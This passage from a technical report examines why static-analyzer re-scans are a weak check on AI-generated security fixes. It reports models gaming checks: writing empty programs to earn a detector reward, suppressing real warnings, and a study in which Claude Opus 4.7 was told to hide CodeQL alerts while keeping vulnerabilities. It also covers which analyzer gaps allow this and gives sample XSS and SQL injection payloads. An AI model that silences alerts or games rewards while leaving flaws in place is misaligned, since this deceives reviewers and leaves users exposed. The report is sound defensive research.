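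The researchers gave three other tools the same applications. PyT was an open source static analyzer, Taint Mode for Python tracked data in a running program, and Acunetix was a commercial scanner that probed the application from outside:

| Tool | No sanitizer (7 cases) | Unsuitable sanitizer (78 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PyT | 0 | 0 |
| Taint Mode for Python | 7 | 0 |
| Acunetix | 4 | 0 |
| DjangoChecker | 7 | 78 |

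Taint Mode found every case where the sanitizer was missing but none where it was wrong. PyT assumed that any value in a template was safe, even where a programmer had turned off automatic escaping. Acunetix may have missed three of the seven simpler cases because its crawler didn't reach the right pages. These tools date from the late 2010s, and a current analyzer might do better.

In 68 of the 85 cases of incorrect sanitization, the program had escaped a value for HTML but put it in a web address, which is often harmless. The researchers managed to run arbitrary JavaScript in 26 cases. At least 19 of those involved an unsuitable sanitizer, because only seven cases had no sanitizer at all. More than half of the 85 came from one application, Netbox, so the combined rate of 13% depends heavily on which applications the researchers chose.

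The counts also depend on how thoroughly a test exercises the program. The study's simple crawler, which follows links but doesn't submit forms, ran between 34% and 84% of each application's Python code. For the application Review Board, using the project's own suite of nearly 3,000 tests raised coverage from 84% to 91% but revealed only one incorrect sanitization, whereas the crawler had found three.

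Django applied the HTML escaping automatically, and the programmer may not have thought about it, so most of these mistakes probably didn't begin with someone choosing the wrong function. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a general-purpose sanitizer covers a whole application than of how well people choose sanitizers.

### Errors in PHP applications

Programmers had to make more of these decisions themselves in the 25 popular PHP applications that *Experience Report* (Dahse and Holz, 2015) examined. The applications had 2.5 million lines of code, and the analysis covered 26,006 data flows. The static analyzer worked backward from each sink and counted a sanitizer or validator only if it processed untrusted data that reached the sink. A search for function names would have included many calls unrelated to security.

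The order page's mistake appears among the pitfalls they describe. Another concerns a validator:

```php
if ((int)$id) { echo $id; }
```

PHP converts `1<svg onload=alert(1)>` to the integer 1, so the check succeeds, but the program then prints the original text, including the script.

Sanitizers made up 53% of the protections, and validators made up the rest. Dahse and Holz's slides chart the incorrectly applied protections without giving totals. Those charts have scales that go no higher than 200, while the correct uses run into the thousands, so the error rate was probably a few percent. Unquoted positions seem to have produced the most SQL errors, although quoted values were about twice as common.

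That rate is lower than the roughly 12% in each of the other two studies, but the three rates aren't really comparable. Klein and colleagues counted distinct functions and excluded ready-made validators, while Dahse and Holz counted every data flow and included simple conversions to integers, which are hard to get wrong. Dahse and Holz also used a static analyzer to identify incorrect uses, and warned that it could make mistakes or misinterpret what a programmer intended.

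### From faulty sanitizers to faulty fixes

None of these studies recorded why a programmer had added a sanitizer. Some sanitizers may have been there from the first version of the program, and others may have come from a tutorial. One filter in the study by Klein and colleagues does look like a response to a bug report:

```javascript
function f(v) {
  return v.replace(/'/g, "").replace(/\(/g, "")
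          .replace(/\)/g, "").replace(/alert/g, "");
}
```

It removes single quotes, parentheses and the word "alert", which is just enough to stop `alert('xss')`, a standard demonstration of cross-site scripting. SemAttack got past it with this:

```
input     alalertert`1`
output    alert`1`
```

Deleting the inner "alert" from a string such as "alalertert" leaves another "alert" behind, and JavaScript can call a function with backticks instead of parentheses. If the programmer tested the filter by repeating the original demonstration, the test would have passed.

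Fixes written in response to alerts could fail either more or less often than sanitizers in general. A programmer who mainly wants to merge a change may stop at the first function that clears the alert. But an alert also identifies the sink and marks the data as dangerous, a danger the author of an ordinary helper function may never have considered. To measure the rate directly, researchers would need to collect patches for injection alerts and attack the patched programs.

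### Alerts recorded as fixed

A project's own records are a poor substitute for that measurement. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) studied five open source projects that had used Coverity for at least five years: Linux, Firefox, Samba, Kodi and oVirt-engine. Unless somebody has dismissed an alert, Coverity marks it as "Fixed" once it no longer detects the problem. Detection can stop because a programmer changed the code, but also because someone deleted the file, changed the tool's settings or installed a new version of Coverity.

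To separate these cases, the researchers compared each alert's history with that of the file containing it. They credited the programmers with a fix if a change to that file reached the main version of the program between the last scan that reported the alert and the first that didn't. They excluded changes that deleted the file or added a suppression comment.

| Project | Alerts that disappeared | With a matching code change |
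|---|---|---|
| Linux | 10,336 | 6,047 (59%) |
| Firefox | 9,522 | 6,193 (65%) |
| Samba | 3,055 | 1,148 (38%) |
| Kodi | 1,538 | 1,146 (75%) |
| oVirt-engine | 1,302 | 905 (70%) |

Across the five projects, about 60% of the alerts that disappeared had a matching code change. Of the others, 758 disappeared because files were deleted and 257 because of suppression comments. Imtiaz and colleagues couldn't determine why about 9,500 disappeared, but they suggest that changes to Coverity or its settings, or edits to a different file, may have been the cause.

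Those figures leave out four episodes in which thousands of alerts of one type appeared together and later disappeared together. In one, Coverity reported 18,016 parse errors in Linux, all of which were gone by the next scan on the same day. A faulty Coverity update caused another. The four episodes involved nearly 32,000 alerts, more than all the other disappearances combined. Including them would have lowered the share with a matching code change to roughly a quarter, so the "Fixed" count would have been a very misleading measure of the programmers' work.

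Renaming a file also made Coverity mark the old alert as fixed and open a new one. Editing a line can do much the same on GitHub.

The 60% is uncertain because a change to the right file at the right time may have nothing to do with the alert, and a real fix in another file wouldn't count. As a partial check, one of the researchers read 125 of the changes the method had counted as fixes. The commit messages (programmers' descriptions of their changes) confirmed that 91 were fixes, and the other 34 messages weren't specific enough to tell.

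The researchers didn't test whether the code changes worked, so a patch that silenced an alert by calling an unsuitable sanitizer would have counted as a fix. The most common alerts were also for problems such as memory leaks and invalid pointers, so the study can't provide a rate for injection.

It does suggest that patch size is little help in spotting a bad patch. The typical fix changed between two and seven lines in the affected file, depending on the project. The one-line patch on the order page wouldn't look unusual in such a project.

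### What programmers do with a warning

In *Challenges with Responding to Static Analysis Tool Alerts*, Imtiaz, Rahman and colleagues (2019) read 280 Stack Overflow questions about analyzer alerts. The most common question was how to ignore or filter alerts, followed by how to check whether an alert was a false positive. The programmers may have had good reasons to filter the alerts, so the questions don't show that they were hiding real flaws. Also, people who knew how to fix their code had no need to ask.

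*Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools* (Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues, 2021) tested whether warnings help people correct insecure code. Some participants saw notifications from the static analyzers SpotBugs or SonarQube, and others were in a control group. In the control group, 96% answered at least one code-correction question incorrectly, compared with 86% of those who saw SonarQube's notifications and 67% of those who saw notifications from SpotBugs.

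The notifications appear to have helped, especially those from SpotBugs, but most people who saw them still chose at least one wrong fix. These percentages don't give a failure rate for individual fixes, because a participant who made one mistake counts the same as one who got everything wrong. Participants in an experiment also have less reason to be careful than programmers who must maintain the code. Still, a programmer can understand that a line is dangerous and choose the wrong fix. Participants who were more confident in their answers were more likely to be right, but confidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

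## How repair tools come to accept a clean re-scan as success

A programmer who gets an injection alert can now pass it to a repair tool, which uses a large language model to edit the code. Before offering the edit as a fix, the tool needs a *correctness oracle*, a check for whether a patch is right. The analyzer that raised the alert is the obvious candidate because the team already has it.

### What the model sees and edits

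GitHub's tool is called Copilot Autofix. According to GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI*, the prompt for a CodeQL alert contains:

- general information about this type of flaw, usually with an example of how to fix it, from the query's help text
- the alert message and its location
- code from the locations along the path from source to sink
- the format for the answer

The model returns an explanation, its edits, and a list of any libraries the project must add, such as one for sanitizing data. GitHub lets the model edit only code that appears in the prompt, to prevent fabrications. The tool then corrects small errors, such as slightly wrong line numbers, and checks the syntax, names and types.

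A capable model could often find the right fix from this. For a page like the shop's order page, the prompt would include the query, which shows that the value is unquoted. The prompt might not include the type of the `id` column, or a database setting that turns off backslash escapes.

Some research tools take more of their guidance from the analyzer. *PredicateFix* (2025) describes how to use the logical conditions inside a CodeQL rule to find example code for the prompt. A snippet counts as a key example if reversing one of those conditions makes the original alert disappear and a new one appear on the snippet. The prompt therefore shows the model code that the rule accepts. This should help the model clear the alert, and it will also help it fix the flaw if the rule correctly distinguishes safe code from unsafe code.

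### GitHub's four checks

To improve Autofix before release, GitHub built an automated test harness. By 2024 it held more than 1,400 alerts from 63 CodeQL queries, all in open source JavaScript and TypeScript projects whose tests ran the code in question. The harness applied each suggested fix and counted it as successful if:

1. the alert disappeared
2. no new alert appeared
3. the edit caused no syntax errors
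4. the outcome of every test in the project stayed the same

GitHub used the results to adjust its prompts and other parts of the tool, and tripled the tool's success rate. It also reviewed some results by hand, partly to check that the automated scores were accurate. The harness has since grown to more than 2,300 alerts, and GitHub says it spot-checks many of the successful fixes. It hasn't said how many of them left the flaw in place.

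The back-office program in C shows how a bad fix could pass. Suppose CodeQL reports this line, where `id` comes from outside:

```c
sprintf(query, "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", id);
```

The model proposes MySQL's own escaping function:

```c
mysql_real_escape_string(db, safe, id, strlen(id));
sprintf(query, "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", safe);
```

If CodeQL has a barrier row for this function, like the one in GitHub's documentation, the four checks go as follows:

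| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert gone | pass | the search stops at the escaping call |
| No new alert | pass | the edit creates no other path to a sink |
| Valid syntax | pass | the program compiles |
| Same test outcomes | pass | looking up order 17 still returns order 17 |

Anyone who sends `0 OR 1=1` still gets every order.

### Why the project's tests don't help

GitHub chose alerts in code that the projects' tests covered, but coverage means only that a test runs the code. A test of the order lookup might request an order that exists and one that doesn't. Developers have no reason to test order `0 OR 1=1`, because no feature of the shop depends on it. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) note in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that the tests in GitHub's checks exercise functionality rather than the flaw.

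The tests also passed before the patch, when everyone agrees the flaw was there, so passing them again isn't evidence that the flaw is gone. A test that attacked the program would have failed on the old code and would pass after a real fix. Read literally, GitHub's fourth condition would count that change in result against the fix, although GitHub presumably means that a fix shouldn't break anything.

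Tests do catch a different kind of bad fix, in which the model clears the alert by removing the feature. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave language models Semgrep warnings as the models wrote web applications. One warning flagged a server for listening on all network addresses, which the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. This typically made the application unreachable, so its functional tests failed.

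### Re-running the analyzer until the alert closes

The first version of Autofix produced one suggestion and left the rest to the programmer. In July 2026, GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* announced a version that works in a loop. In pseudocode:

```
repair(alert):
    read the relevant files
    repeat:
        edit the code
        run CodeQL again
    until the alert is gone
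    open a draft pull request
```

This usually takes two to four minutes. The pull request includes an explanation of why the change closes the alert and a list of the steps the tool took to validate it. GitHub says the re-run confirms that the fix closes the alert and validates that the fix works. The re-run does confirm that the alert is closed, but it shows that the fix works only if CodeQL is right about the new code.

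GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* calls the service best-effort and gives some limits. The service re-runs CodeQL with the standard query set, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert from a custom query or from the larger `security-extended` set. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools. These limits concern alerts that the tool can't re-check, rather than alerts that disappear while the vulnerability remains.

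GitHub acknowledges the second problem in its documentation on the security features, which warns that Autofix may suggest changes that "fail to remediate the underlying vulnerability" or fix only part of it. GitHub tells users to review every suggestion before accepting it. Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning*, which covers the Azure DevOps version, says that the suggestions "aren't guaranteed to be correct, complete, or secure" and tells users to test them before merging.

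A human reviewer could catch the bad fix in the C program, because the edited code shows that the quotation marks are missing. But GitHub says it offers Autofix partly because developers often have little training in secure coding, and many of the same developers will review the fixes. They'll also see a clean scan, passing tests and a fluent explanation whether the fix removes the vulnerability or only silences the alert.

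### Other tools with the same stopping rule

Snyk's tool retrieves relevant examples from a database of more than 35,000 fixes by the company's security experts, and the model then writes several candidate fixes. Snyk's *Fix code vulnerabilities automatically* explains that the analyzer checks that each candidate removes the vulnerability and adds no new one. If a candidate fails, the tool passes the error back to the model and tries again. Programmers see only the suggestions that pass, which Snyk requires them to review.

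Snyk also has a broader agent that runs the project's existing tests after the re-scan. According to Snyk's *Remediation Agent*, the agent's command-line version has an `--auto-approve` option that applies fixes without asking and continues after test failures. With this option on, the re-scan may be the only check a bad fix has to pass before human review.

Sonar (formerly SonarSource) says in *Remediation Agent* that the agent makes sure its fixes are correct by running Sonar's analysis engine again on the changed code. Only fixes that resolve the issue without creating new ones become pull requests, and the customer's developers decide whether to merge them.

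Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) say in *CodeCureAgent* that earlier academic tools either checked only that the warning had disappeared or relied on weak methods, such as asking a language model to rank candidate fixes. Their system builds the project, reruns the analyzer and runs the tests. If any step fails, the model gets the error and tries again. The model may also edit a test that it judges to be wrong.

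CodeCureAgent produced changes that passed all three steps for 968 of 1,000 SonarQube warnings. One of the researchers inspected the results for 291 warnings, each from a different rule, and judged 251 (86%) to be correct. For the warnings that the system correctly recognized as real, 178 fixes passed the checks, and 170 of those were correct.

Most of the other errors came from suppression. When CodeCureAgent classifies a warning as a false alarm, it adds a comment that hides the warning. Of the 100 inspected warnings that it had classified as false alarms, 19 were misclassified. The build, the re-scan and the tests are very unlikely to catch that mistake.

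We can't learn much about injection from these figures, because 88% of the warnings were about style and maintainability and only 1.2% were about vulnerabilities. Satisfying a rule about method names fixes the problem, but an injection rule is only a proxy for how the database will read a query, so code can satisfy the rule and still be vulnerable.

### The arithmetic of selection

How many bad fixes get through depends on how good the model's edits are before anyone checks them. Suppose a share *r* of its edits are real fixes. A real fix clears the alert with probability *a*, and an edit that leaves the flaw clears it with probability *b*. Among the edits that pass the re-scan, the share that leave the flaw is:

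(1 − *r*)*b* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Say 70% of edits are real fixes, 95% of real fixes clear the alert, and 20% of the other edits clear it too. Out of 100 edits:

```
70 real fixes     x 95%  =  66.5 accepted
30 other edits    x 20%  =   6.0 accepted
total accepted              72.5
flaw remains      6 / 72.5 = 8.3%
```

Now suppose the analyzer is the same, but the alerts are harder and only 10% of edits are real fixes. The re-scan accepts 9.5 real fixes and 18 other edits, so about 65% of the accepted edits leave the vulnerability in place. To judge how far to trust a clean re-scan, a team needs to know the share of edits that are real fixes as well as the analyzer's quality.

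Retrying changes the totals. If the tool stops at the first edit that clears the alert, and each new attempt has the same chances as the first, then 100 alerts end up like this:

| Real fixes among edits | Attempts allowed | Fixed | Silenced | Still open | Silenced share of accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 66.5 | 6.0 | 27.5 | 8.3% |
| 70% | 3 | 89.8 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 72.5 | 65% |
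| 10% | 3 | 21.4 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 65% |

The silenced share stays the same because every accepted edit passed the same check, whichever attempt it came from. But the number of silenced alerts rises, from 6 to 8.1 in the easier case. Those extra alerts would otherwise have stayed open, and somebody might have dealt with them.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem with programming exercises. They had models generate many solutions to each exercise, kept those that passed a limited set of tests, and then ran a more thorough set. Weaker models had a higher share of solutions that passed the first set but failed the second, and more attempts couldn't reduce that share. When they also penalized wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for a weak model when the penalty was high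 enough.

In practice, the share of accepted edits that leave the flaw probably rises with more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues point out that problems that take more attempts tend to be harder, and harder problems produce more false passes. If half the alerts are like the easier of the two invented cases and half are like the harder one, 24% of accepted edits leave the flaw when the tool gets one attempt, and 30% when it gets three. The easy alerts mostly close on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones.

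Repair tools also give the model the reason its last edit failed, so the attempts aren't independent. This feedback could help if it reveals a path the model had missed, but it could also raise *b* by showing the model which edits pass the analyzer. The arithmetic doesn't determine which effect is larger.

### The case for re-scanning

In the easier example, 30% of the model's edits left the flaw in place. For every 100 edits, the re-scan rejected 24 of the 30 bad ones and only 3.5 of the 70 good ones, so 8.3% of the accepted edits were still flawed. Dropping the re-scan would raise that share to 30%.

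A re-scan also needs very little preparation and works for any alert the analyzer can raise again. An attack on the program would be better evidence, but a person or tool must first produce an exploit. CodeMender, Google's repair tool, re-runs a verified exploit before it accepts a patch, according to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*.

Analyzer feedback can also add little to the amount of text a model generates. When Lunghi and colleagues gave models the warnings during generation, the models produced 0.9 to 1.9 times as much text as they did without guidance, compared with up to 24 times for methods that revised whole programs. According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), continuous analyzer feedback filters out invented code and helps models find the right place to edit, but it lengthens running times and prompts.

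GitHub, Snyk and Sonar all present the re-scan as one layer, followed by human review. This is reasonable if the reviewer looks for what the analyzer could have missed. It becomes a problem when a team uses the clean re-scan as its measure of success. On one of the benchmarks Lunghi and colleagues used, analyzer guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge found a significant gain in security in only two.

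### Analyzer output as a training reward

A repair loop uses the analyzer to choose among a model's edits. Developers can also use the analyzer to train the model through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn high rewards.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called REAL. For security tasks, its detector looks for paths from sources to sinks without proper sanitization. The code earns a quality reward of 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. In early experiments that used only this reward, the model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

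The researchers therefore added a reward for passing unit tests:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

Both parts of the reward mattered. Before training, the smallest model wrote code that passed the detector 54% of the time on a set of database tasks. Training on unit tests alone reduced this to 5%. Training on the detector alone raised it to 100%, but only 35% of the programs passed their tests. With the combined reward, 69% passed both.

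Two larger models trained with the combined reward passed the detector on every database task. But the same detector supplied both the reward and the score, and it uses rules of thumb to recognize sanitization. A program with an unsuitable sanitizer that the detector accepts would therefore score the same as one with a real fix. In the paper's example, the model learned to use prepared statements, which remove the flaw, so at least some of the improvement was real.

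*SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts a penalty when Bandit, a Python analyzer, reports findings. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) rejects CodeQL as too slow to score the thousands of programs a model writes in each training step, and instead uses a second language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. That model has no fixed list of sanitizers, but it can also make mistakes.

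The difficulty is partly that better rewards are scarce. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results to reward ordinary bug fixes, but notes that for vulnerabilities, signals from running the code are often weak or unavailable.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) warns that if a project's tests accept a patch that doesn't solve the problem, training rewards the wrong behavior. The same would apply to a detector that accepts `mysql_real_escape_string` around an unquoted number. That mistake leaves one query open to attack in a repair loop, but in training it makes the model more likely to write the same patch in other programs.

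## Machine-written changes that remove the alert and keep the flaw

The number of bad fixes that get past a re-scan depends partly on *b*, the probability that an edit clears the alert without removing the flaw. The earlier arithmetic used an assumed value of 20%. Cao and colleagues measured something close to *b* by having a language model rewrite vulnerable code and then running CodeQL again. They told the model to keep the vulnerability, so when an alert disappeared, the flaw should still have been there.

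### Rewriting a function that stays vulnerable

The code came from VulcaN, a collection of confirmed flaws in packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. For each flaw, people had marked the line where untrusted data enters and the line where it does harm. The experiment needed those marks to exclude false alarms, which can be silenced without leaving anyone at risk. CodeQL reported a matching flow for 173 of the 259 marked pairs. The researchers dropped one flow in hard-to-read code, which left 172.

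Claude Opus 4.7 made three independent attempts at each flow, and each attempt went like this:

1. The model saw the alert, including the path from source to sink, and the functions along that path. It saw none of CodeQL's rules.
2. It chose one place on the path to change and wrote a one-line reason that would suit routine maintenance, such as making the code easier to read.
3. It rewrote the function at that place, keeping the function's interface and the vulnerability. The instructions ruled out obvious disguises.
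4. CodeQL scanned the package again.
5. A researcher checked whether the alert had gone and, if so, traced the data by hand to confirm that it still reached the sink without effective sanitization. A second researcher rechecked every success.

An alert can also disappear because a scan has failed. In each of the 70 successful rewrites, the researchers therefore restored only the operation they suspected, then scanned again. The alert came back every time.

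Those 70 came from 514 valid attempts, a rate of 13.6%. More attempts silenced more flows:

| Attempts per flow | Flows silenced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% |
| 3 | 26.2% |

The successes clustered on about 45 flows, so three attempts hid a smaller share of flows than the roughly 35% expected if every flow had been equally easy to hide.

In 63 of the 70 cases, CodeQL reported nothing else under the same rule in the rewritten function, so a programmer checking that function would have seen a clean result. In the other seven, an alert for a different flow remained, usually because the same value reached a second dangerous call.

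All the attempts together cost about $23 in model fees, or 51 cents per silenced flow. That cost wouldn't deter someone who wanted to get a vulnerability past a project's scanner.

### The same model without the alert

Cao and colleagues also asked the model to refactor the same functions, that is, to reorganize the code without changing what it does. This time the prompt didn't mention a vulnerability, alert or analyzer. CodeQL still reported the original flow after each of the 516 attempts.

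The typical refactoring changed 14 lines, while the typical silencing rewrite changed three. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it will hide a flaw. A reviewer who reads large changes closely and skims small ones would be skimming the riskier kind here.

Zero in 172 flows is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. The three refactorings of each function were usually very similar, so the test covered fewer than 516 distinct edits. Even so, it's good evidence that tidying code rarely silences an alert by accident, and that the danger comes from edits made with knowledge of the alert.

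A repair tool falls between these two conditions. Its model is given the alert and its edits must pass a re-scan, but the goal is to fix the flaw. Its failed edits might therefore lose the flow less than 13.6% of the time. That is uncertain, because many repair tools tell the model why its last edit failed, while each attempt in this experiment started afresh. The full value of *b* must also include edits that add an unsuitable sanitizer, which the experiment excluded.

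### Where CodeQL lost the data

CodeQL doesn't analyze the code inside most library functions. It relies on handwritten *summaries*, which state how taint passes from a function's inputs to its outputs. If a summary leaves out one of the outputs, the search ends there, just as it does at a barrier. The 70 rewrites used gaps of these kinds:

| Where CodeQL stopped following the data | Rewrites |
|---|---|
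| Parsing a web address, where the summary covers only some parts of the result | 43 |
| Joining a list of strings, where the summary covers only some ways of doing it | 17 |
| Calling a summarized function indirectly, or copying a list item by item before using it | 4 |
| A library function with no summary, although a close relative has one | 3 |
| Code that chooses a function or a field name while the program runs | 3 |

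In one example, a function built a shell command by adding a request parameter to fixed text. The rewritten version built the command from a list of pieces. The program still ran exactly the same command, but the change looked like it made the code more readable.

Of these 70 rewrites, 64 went through functions that CodeQL already models. A list of the functions an analyzer supports can therefore make its coverage look better than it is, because the analyzer may model only part of a listed function's behavior. SonarSource had a similar problem with `stripslashes()`.

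CodeQL was much better at following ordinary code. The model tried passing the value through extra variables 45 times and unpacking it from an object 74 times, and none of those attempts worked.

Some of the gaps may be deliberate. Cao and colleagues note that not marking part of a parsed address as tainted could be a choice to reduce false alarms, in which case closing the gap would produce more of them.

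The experiment used CodeQL 2.22.4. When the researchers repeated the scans with version 2.27.3, all 70 rewrites still silenced their alerts, and none of the other 444 attempts lost theirs.

### What the silencing rates cover

The study excluded any rewrite that sanitized the input, so its rates measure lost flows, not misplaced trust in sanitizers. It would have excluded the patch on the order page, and also the order page itself, since none of the 172 flows was a SQL injection.

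Of the flows, 105 were path traversal, 60 were command injection and seven were cross-site scripting. The model succeeded in 16.9% of its attempts on path traversal and 8.9% of those on command injection, so the overall rate depends on the mix. The gap in parsing web addresses, which helped only with path traversal, produced 43 of the 70 successes. A project with mostly SQL alerts could have a very different rate.

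Cao and colleagues judged that a vulnerability had survived if the data still reached the sink without effective sanitization. They didn't build exploits to check. Their test is reasonable for flaws that were already confirmed, and most of the rewritten programs are probably still open to attack. But a rewrite might have changed the data slightly before it reached the sink, enough to stop a particular exploit, and reading the code won't always reveal that.

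The researchers also judged for themselves whether each change looked natural, and they knew whether it had silenced the alert. No package maintainer reviewed the changes, so we don't know how many would have been merged.

Other features of the study probably make its rates too low for the task it set. It used one model and stopped after three attempts, when the success rate was still rising. The second researcher rechecked every success but only a tenth of the other attempts, so the final count is more likely to omit real silencing rewrites than to include false ones.

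### Patches that clear the alert and patches that are correct

*PredicateFix* describes how to find useful examples for a prompt. It also reports how many alerts each model's patches cleared when the model was trying to fix the flaw, and how many of those patches the researchers judged correct after reading them.

The test set had 117 vulnerabilities from real projects, most of them in JavaScript or Java. In the basic setup, the model received a description of the alert and the code around it. In the full setup, the tool added an example of code that the CodeQL rule accepts, tried another example if the alert remained, and stopped at the first patch that cleared it.

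| Model | Basic: cleared | Basic: correct | With examples: cleared | With examples: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 59 | 92 | 75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 49 | 84 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 47 | 88 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 51 | 84 | 74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 56 | 91 | 81 |
| Qwen2 | 55 | 46 | 85 | 73 |

In the basic setup, the six models together cleared 357 alerts, and 308 of those patches (86%) were correct. With examples, they cleared 524 alerts, and 445 patches (85%) were correct. In both setups, about one in seven patches that cleared a CodeQL alert was wrong. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

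The examples led to 137 more correct patches, but also to 30 more incorrect ones that cleared the alert. Incorrect patches accounted for 18% of the 167 additional cleared alerts, slightly more than the 14% in the basic setup. This fits the idea that later attempts go to harder alerts, where false passes are more common. The difference is small, though, and all six models worked on the same 117 vulnerabilities.

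The researchers were looking for patches that removed or broke something the program was supposed to do. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o responded to a warning about an unsafe server configuration by discarding the existing configuration, which broke the code. A patch that kept the program working but left it open to attack wouldn't necessarily have counted as "incorrect" in these figures.

The researchers didn't attack the patched programs either, so we can't treat the one in seven as a rate of silenced alerts, and some of the 445 "correct" patches may still contain a flaw. The one-in-seven figure is better evidence of what happens when a re-scan is the only automatic check. The tool ran no project tests, which would have caught some of the broken programs. The gap between plausible and correct fixes was smaller in the CodeCureAgent evaluation by Joos and colleagues, where patches also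 had to build and pass the project's tests. Among the 291 warnings inspected by hand, 89.0% of the fixes were plausible and 86.3% were correct. But most of those warnings were about style and maintainability, so they were probably easier to fix.

### Thirteen accidental disappearances

PredicateFix found alerts that people had cleared unintentionally. To build its test set, the paper combined several collections of published vulnerabilities, 6,027 entries in all, each with the developers' own patch. For the entries in four languages, it ran CodeQL on the code before and after the patch to find alerts that had disappeared.

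They then read the commits and discarded 13 in which the alert had disappeared for an unrelated reason. In some, the developers had switched to a library function that CodeQL didn't cover. That left 117 vulnerabilities, so roughly one in ten of the disappearances they examined was accidental.

Those commits were all already recorded as security patches, which should make a real fix more likely than usual. The share of accidents could well be higher in everyday development, where people change code for many other reasons. But the count doesn't show that 13 vulnerabilities survived, because some of the alerts may have been false alarms.

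Cao and colleagues found no accidents in 516 refactorings. This result and PredicateFix's can both be right because they have different denominators. PredicateFix started with a large collection of commits and counted accidents only among the few that cleared an alert, so accidents could be rare among all edits and still make up a tenth of the disappearances. The human developers could also replace one library with another, which is a bigger change than most of the model's refactorings.

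### Benchmarks that attack the patch

Directly measuring how often patches remove the alert but keep the flaw requires checking each patch both with the analyzer and with an exploit or expert review. Studies of machine-written patches often include only one of these checks.

*PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested patches by running exploits against them. It covered 230 known vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, each set up in a sealed environment with an attack that worked on the original code. To succeed, a patch had to stop the attack and pass the project's tests of normal behavior. The best system on a single attempt was the coding agent SWE-Agent running Gemini 2.5, which was given the location of the vulnerable function. Its patches stopped the attack in 61 cases, and 53 of those (23% of the 230) also passed the project's tests.

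The remaining 169 patches failed the exploit test, some because they didn't compile. PatchEval didn't run an analyzer on them, so we don't know how many would have passed a re-scan. Someone could still check using the researchers' published data, at least for the vulnerabilities that an analyzer detects in the original code.

Scores rose sharply with feedback. Gemini 2.5 on its own went from 52 repairs to 122 after five rounds and 134 after ten. But the feedback included results from the same exploit tests that decided the score, and a model can fit a patch to one attack much as it can fit one to a single analyzer. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) attacked patches that had already blocked one exploit and found a different exploit that worked in 41% of runs.

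Newer results are better, but most vulnerabilities still go unrepaired. *Vul4Py* (2026) pairs each of 100 Python vulnerabilities with an exploit test and the project's own functional tests. The best coding agent repaired 41, while the best directly prompted model repaired four. Both used the same model, so most of the difference must come from the agent's added abilities, such as exploring the project and running code. *Vul4Py* doesn't compare its exploit test results with an analyzer's findings either.

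Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, gave 14 models a harder version of the task. Each model received only the vulnerable Java function and had one attempt to fix it. This makes choosing a sanitizer especially hard, because the query or page that determines how the value should be sanitized may be in another function. The 15 real vulnerabilities included injection and cross-site scripting, and the study used exploit tests to judge the patches.

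### A check on the wrong value

Garg and colleagues also used 41 artificial vulnerabilities, which a smaller language model had created in earlier research by altering code that was already fixed. One of these is a good example of a machine-written change that keeps a security check but makes it useless. The program inserts a value into a web address, and the developers' fix examines the finished address for path traversal:

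```java
if (PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(newRelativeUrl).matches()) { /* reject */ }
```

The altered version examines a different variable:

```java
if (PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(name).matches()) { /* reject */ }
```

Here `name` is the name of the parameter, such as `file`, and the attacker's text is in its value. The program still contains a path traversal check in the right place and with the right pattern, but it never runs on the attacker's text. The exploit test failed on this version just as it had on the original vulnerable code.

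An analyzer that records which value a guard has checked should still raise an alert here, but one that accepts any nearby check would miss the flaw. We can't estimate from this example how often repair tools make such a mistake, because the researchers created vulnerabilities on purpose and kept only the roughly 4% of candidates that reproduced the original test failures.

### Code that passes a scan and fails an attack

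At least one study of newly written code reports both analyzer results and exploit attempts. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) began with 654 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found a problem. One AI agent suggested weaknesses that each file might contain, and another tried to exploit them. The attacks produced 120 confirmed exploits and 20 partial ones, and more than one file in eight had a confirmed vulnerability.

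The true share could be higher, because the second agent attacked only the weaknesses the first had suggested, and a failed attack doesn't prove that code is safe. But these files weren't repairs, so the figure covers flaws the analyzers never reported rather than flaws whose alerts an edit had removed. It also combines flaws missed for all reasons, including missing rules, lost flows and unsuitable sanitizers.

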